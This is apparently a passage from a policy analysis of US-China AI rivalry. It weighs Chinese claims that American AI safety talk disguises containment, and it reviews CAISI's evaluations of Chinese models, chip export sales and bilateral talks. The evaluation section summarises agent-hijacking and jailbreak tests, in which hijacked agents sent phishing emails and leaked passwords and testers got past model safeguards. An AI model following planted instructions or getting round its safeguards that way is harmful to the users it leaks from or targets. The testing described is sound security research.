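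The foreign ministry was much more restrained. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and serve nobody, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). "Fear-mongering" implies exaggeration, but Guo did not allege a hidden aim.

| Date | Speaker | Object of the complaint | Accusation | American retreat from safety |
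|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Foreign ministry, in Global Times | Vance's remarks on authoritarian regimes | Ideological division, overstretched security | Not mentioned |
| Feb 2025 | Fu | Efforts to block Chinese technology | Obstructing cooperation on safety | Not mentioned |
| Aug 2025 | Lan | Kill switches and trackers in chips | Security rules as containment | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Ng and Chan | Security restrictions on AI | One country's security placed above others' | Not in the reported remarks |
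| Aug 2026 | Yuyuan Tantian | Anthropic and Washington | Lax rules at home, binding ones abroad | Yes, citing the June 2026 order |
| Sept 2026 | Editorial, in The Straits Times | Amodei's essay | Containment presented as safety | Not in the quoted passages |

### Can an openly stated aim be a pretext?

Amodei published his aim in plain words, so the concealment that a pretext needs is hard to find here. The aim wasn't new, either. Anthropic had written in a policy paper in May that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI, and the state-run Science and Technology Daily had attacked the paper two weeks later.

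Chinese critics disagreed about whether the agenda was hidden. The Global Times' editors described a hidden agenda beneath a rational surface, but Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was "explicitly seeking to widen" the American lead. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) combined the two views, arguing that the proposal had torn off a disguise that some people in American technology had been wearing. That would make the essay an admission that earlier safety talk was a disguise, but Anthropic had already been open about wanting democracies to lead.

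A better Chinese argument is that the safety case can lend legitimacy to chip controls even when their other purposes are not hidden, because people who would never support the controls to help American companies may support them to prevent a catastrophe. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, came close to this argument when he told the newspaper that the essay put safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into one framework. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but it claims less than the charge of pretext does, because it would hold even if Amodei believed every word he wrote.

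Whether safety justifies the chip controls depends partly on how American companies use their lead. Denying China chips would have made AI safer, as Amodei claims, if the companies used a wider lead to slow down. If they kept racing, the Chinese critics would have been right about its effect. The answer also depends on whether Washington would relax the controls in return for a verifiable Chinese slowdown. Castillo and Chan reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

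Amodei's follow-up essay in November still gave priority to keeping authoritarian states from building AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. Lifland would also try to slow China down, but only if negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. It is therefore possible to accept the case for AI safety and treat containment as a last resort, which suggests that Amodei's order of priorities comes from his views on China as much as from his views on AI.

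The suspicion also appears outside Chinese state media. In the American newsletter article *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying that he was doing so.

### Scholars and engineers

Chinese scholars who work on AI safety mostly complained about the US-China rivalry without calling safety a cover for it. In June 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote that Washington had moved from "innovation governance towards strategic competition" and that the language of winning the race now dominated its policy debates. Xiao worried that rivalry would make cooperation on risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse politically difficult just when both countries most needed it, and did not welcome the shift as an admission that safety had been a pretext. In the same collection, *Development,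 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao proposed that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and listed loss of control over advanced AI among their shared risks.

On 3 September, four days after the Yuyuan Tantian post, Xiao gave nearly the opposite account of the June order, describing it and that month's security memorandum as signs that Washington was taking AI safety more seriously and that the two governments were converging. Xiao also criticized Beijing for never having published a clear agenda for the talks. Ten days later, Xiao told Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions on China to protect his company's competitive advantage, a view that is compatible with believing AI's risks are real.

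The scholars and experts cited here are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Xiao and Sun both wrote in English for readers they hoped to persuade, and their centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington. A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote and which of their sentences to print.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) offers another explanation for the distrust. She argues that political analysts in Beijing infer American motives from company accounts and opinion polls, and often miss how sincerely Americans such as Amodei hold their beliefs about democracy and AI. When she explained Amodei's worldview to a Chinese acquaintance, the acquaintance found it too simple to be credible. Chinese engineers had long thought they shared their American counterparts' outlook, and many were now furious.

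One of them, Liu Shengyu of the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide the best AI cheaply to everyone. He feared that a few companies would control it, an objection to monopoly that would apply even if China were not involved.

### Other causes of the sharper tone

The harshest of these statements came more than a year after Washington's turn, and several causes were more recent. One was that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones. Yuyuan Tantian cited a Stanford estimate of about 2.7% for the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and took Kimi K3 as proof that American models were becoming replaceable. China therefore had more to lose from new restrictions and less reason to be polite about them.

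Anthropic could also have become a target for Beijing even if AISI had kept its name. In 2025 it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing American national security, and it later accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared Anthropic's Mythos model could be used as a weapon against China, and asked why they could not have it for normal purposes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

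The American turn may still have helped make Anthropic a target of the claim that safety is a pretext for containment. Once the government stopped speaking about safety, Anthropic became the most prominent American voice combining warnings about AI with support for limits on China. But as early as February 2026, Fudan scholars Yao and Li (2026) noted in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* that the company and the administration were fighting over who defines AI safety. That dispute counts against the view of some Chinese critics that the two are part of a single containment campaign.

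## What the two governments did: model tests, chip sales and talks

Trade decisions and model tests require more of a government than speeches do, so they may be better evidence of why it restricts Chinese AI. After its 2025 turn from AI safety to security and dominance, Washington published tests of Chinese models, allowed China to buy chips it had previously withheld, and opened talks with China on AI risks. The tests were openly competitive in part, but the chip sales are hard to explain as an attempt to contain China.

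### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the Action Plan had called for. Its staff compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), GPT-5-mini matched DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average.

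The largest gaps were in security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a forbidden request so that the model answers it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

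CAISI also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and put DeepSeek's rate at four times that of the American models. The rates were fairly low. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

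Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and announced that "American AI dominates", a conclusion that CAISI's staff had expressly declined to draw. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the staff wrote that their measurements had known "methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior to any other.

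Four more evaluations had followed by July 2026. The last was a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has also replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

| Published | Chinese model | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak | Four times the US rate |
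| Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model yet, below leading US models | Not reported | Matched 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with a US model from December 2025 | Mixed | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking only: well below leading US models | Did not prevent work on exploits | Not reported |

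On 17 September 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and found it the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that researchers at Anthropic then got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on China, so its figures need independent checking. They are at least plausible, because CAISI had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, never refused when set to work building exploits.

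### Whether the measurements are sound

CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind American models, but DeepSeek's own results put it level with ones about two months old. This disagreement makes the estimate a good place to check CAISI's methods.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing, to give each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated these values from the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

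The gap between the models varied widely across benchmarks. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics contest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Giving mathematics more weight would have shrunk the overall gap. However, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its own set-up. Because PortBench is private, it is harder to train for than a public test, but outsiders can't rerun it.

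UK AISI's own hacking tests had a similar result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

CAISI also published results that were favorable to Chinese companies. V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the 2025 finding on cost. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly known attack hijacked the model, and it refused most malicious hacking requests even when jailbroken. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably not have used that prompt.

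The comparison of safeguards is less fair. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used the American models through online services, with the companies' extra filters switched on, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It therefore compared complete American products with the Chinese models alone, and it warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might have given different results. The comparison is appropriate for assessing the risk from a criminal who downloads the weights, and who can remove the refusals anyway, but not for assessing what a customer of Z.ai's website would encounter.

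Some readers also drew conclusions that the 2025 report didn't support. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford objected to claims that the models were spying on users, since CAISI had produced no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in the weights. A company can release a model with defects such as weak safeguards without any hostile intent.

Chinese models are politically biased, though the size of the bias depends on the measure. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a *PNAS Nexus* study of nine models, in which the Chinese ones refused 30% to 60% of 145 sensitive questions and the Western ones refused 0% to 3%. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the official line. But CAISI's own results for Kimi K2 show little censorship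 in English and almost none in Spanish or Arabic, so the bias mostly affects people who write in Chinese.

### The choice of models

Accurate tests can still serve a competitive purpose, and here the choice of models matters more than the test method. In 2024 AISI and its British counterpart jointly published pre-release tests of American models. Since AISI's name changed, the publications NIST lists include assessments of several Chinese models but no comparable report on an American one. The reports on Chinese models use American models as the standard of comparison.

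CAISI does test American models, under voluntary agreements with their developers. The June 2026 order then moved the government's testing of the models' hacking skills into a classified process. A Wall Street Journal article cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) described the White House as reining in CAISI as security concerns grew. The public therefore learns much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

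Part of this has an innocent explanation. Anyone may test an open-weight model and publish the results, but American companies probably share unreleased models only if the government keeps the details private. The comparisons also don't always make American models look safe. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American companies' filters to measure raw capability, and if that is the danger, most of it was in the United States.

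The political test is harder to defend as safety work. CAISI measured how far GPT-5 agreed with the Chinese Communist Party, but not how far any model agreed with the American government. A neutral study of political bias would have measured both. CAISI's published assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political test, so its work became more technical even as the language around it became more grandiose. The centre is now called CAISSI, as part of what *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) described as a campaign to rename AI "SI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists securing American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks.

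In Congress, commercial and security worries are hard to separate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opened a November report on Chinese models by warning about foreign technology sold "at a price American competitors cannot match". The report's first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", comes before the measures for finding out where Chinese models are running.

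Chinese editors noticed the same mixture in an American think-tank report that urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Their introduction to a translation of the report, reprinted in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), said that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the state to suppress China. That claim is too strong for CAISI's tests, because Z.ai may lose customers abroad after a published warning but remains free to train its next model.

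### Selling the chips

Chip controls do affect training, and here the administration acted contrary to its rhetoric. In April 2025 it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. The administration cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it agreed to grant licences, and Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China, and said he had asked for 20%.

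On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip, but not its newer Blackwell chips. The United States would get 25%. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming denial. Exporters had to get the chips tested in the United States, limit Chinese sales to half the volume sold to American customers, and show that buyers had procedures to prevent military use. The government would collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

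These sales support the suspicion that Washington's stated reason is not its real one, but they undermine the idea that its real reason is to hold China back. A 25% payment does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, so a government that allows sales on those terms either never thought the danger was very large or was willing to accept it for money. But a government trying to contain China would not have allowed the sales at all.

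Supporters of the chip sales reply that the sales also serve security. If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the revenue to improve their own chips, and Washington can still cut off the supply of Nvidia's. Lutnick made this argument when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted". It is strongest for the H20, which was well behind the best American chips. It is weaker for the H200, which gives Chinese companies more help in training frontier models, so Washington gives up more in return for their dependence.

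The terms of sale don't fit this strategy very well either. A seller who wants customers to become dependent would not cap their purchases or add 25% to the cost. The rule looks most like a compromise between officials who wanted different things, since the cap makes sense if the chips are dangerous and the payment if the purpose is revenue.

Beijing was wary of the chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington reopened sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained backdoors, citing American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Yuyuan Tantian called the H20 neither advanced nor safe, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

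The fear had some basis in those proposals. But Beijing had complained for years that Washington withheld chips, and it became suspicious of the H20 just as the chip became available again. Refusing the H20 protected Chinese chipmakers and helped Beijing bargain for better chips. If an American security argument is a pretext because it also helps American companies, then so is Beijing's security argument against the H20.

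### WAICO, the talks and the alert channel

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and a year later it gave Beijing an institution of its own. Meanwhile, the network of safety institutes that China was absent from in 2024 had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Beijing can now respond to exclusion by inviting other countries to join a body it helped design. Its complaint about "exclusive groups" is therefore less urgent, and will be harder to sustain if WAICO mainly serves China's partners.

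The two governments also talked directly, agreeing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. Their teams discussed AI in September, during trade consultations held around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. The exchanges were "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The trade setting may have helped, because the negotiators had a working relationship and things to exchange. But it also let either side treat AI risk, like tariffs, as something to bargain with.

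According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said on 10 November that a dialogue in Shenzhen the following week would set up a direct channel for the incident alerts that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed on 17 November that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident and still claim it had kept its promise. The value of the Shenzhen talks depends on whether the negotiators settled these details.

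Even a vague channel goes further than the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the two sides mainly described their concerns. But both governments gave up very little by agreeing to the channel, so it is weak evidence about their motives and almost none about chips.

### Beijing's own security measures

China's industry ministry also acted against American software, issuing its notice about a backdoor in Claude Code, and Alibaba reportedly banned the tool. The complaint was specific enough for outside experts to check, which makes it better evidence than the general suspicion of the H20. But Alibaba develops the Qwen models, which compete with Claude, and Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services. A ban therefore did Alibaba little harm and may have helped it. An American critic could call the notice protectionism by the same reasoning that Chinese critics apply to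 CAISI.

China's domestic rules make politics more central to safety than anything CAISI has done. In 2023 the government ordered companies to make their models keep to "core socialist values", a euphemism for the party's narratives, according to The Washington Times (2025). The rule is binding on companies, and Chinese regulators treat a model's disagreement with the party as a risk to prevent. CAISI reports agreement with the party as a flaw, but its reports are not binding.

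This is probably not another pretext, because Beijing states its political aim in the rules themselves, just as Washington is open about wanting to keep its lead. The rules also burden Chinese companies, which suggests that Beijing is serious about them.

### Where conduct and rhetoric conflict

The sharpest conflict in American policy is between selling chips to China and refusing to slow AI development. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up, but nine months earlier he had approved the sale of chips that also help it catch up. Neither containment nor fear of AI explains both decisions. The commercial interests of American technology companies explain them better, since most of those companies would lose money from a pause and Nvidia would gain from the sales. This explanation is incomplete, because the administration still withheld Blackwell chips that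 Nvidia would have liked to sell.

Chinese officials demanded access to American technology and then warned their own companies against using it. A wish for self-sufficiency explains this, so the security warnings need not have been invented. Each government seems to have had real security concerns, but to have compromised on them or pressed them harder when it had something else to gain. A Chinese critic can therefore cite the H200 sales to show that Washington would compromise on security for other gains, but the same sales are the best evidence that keeping chips from China was not its overriding aim.
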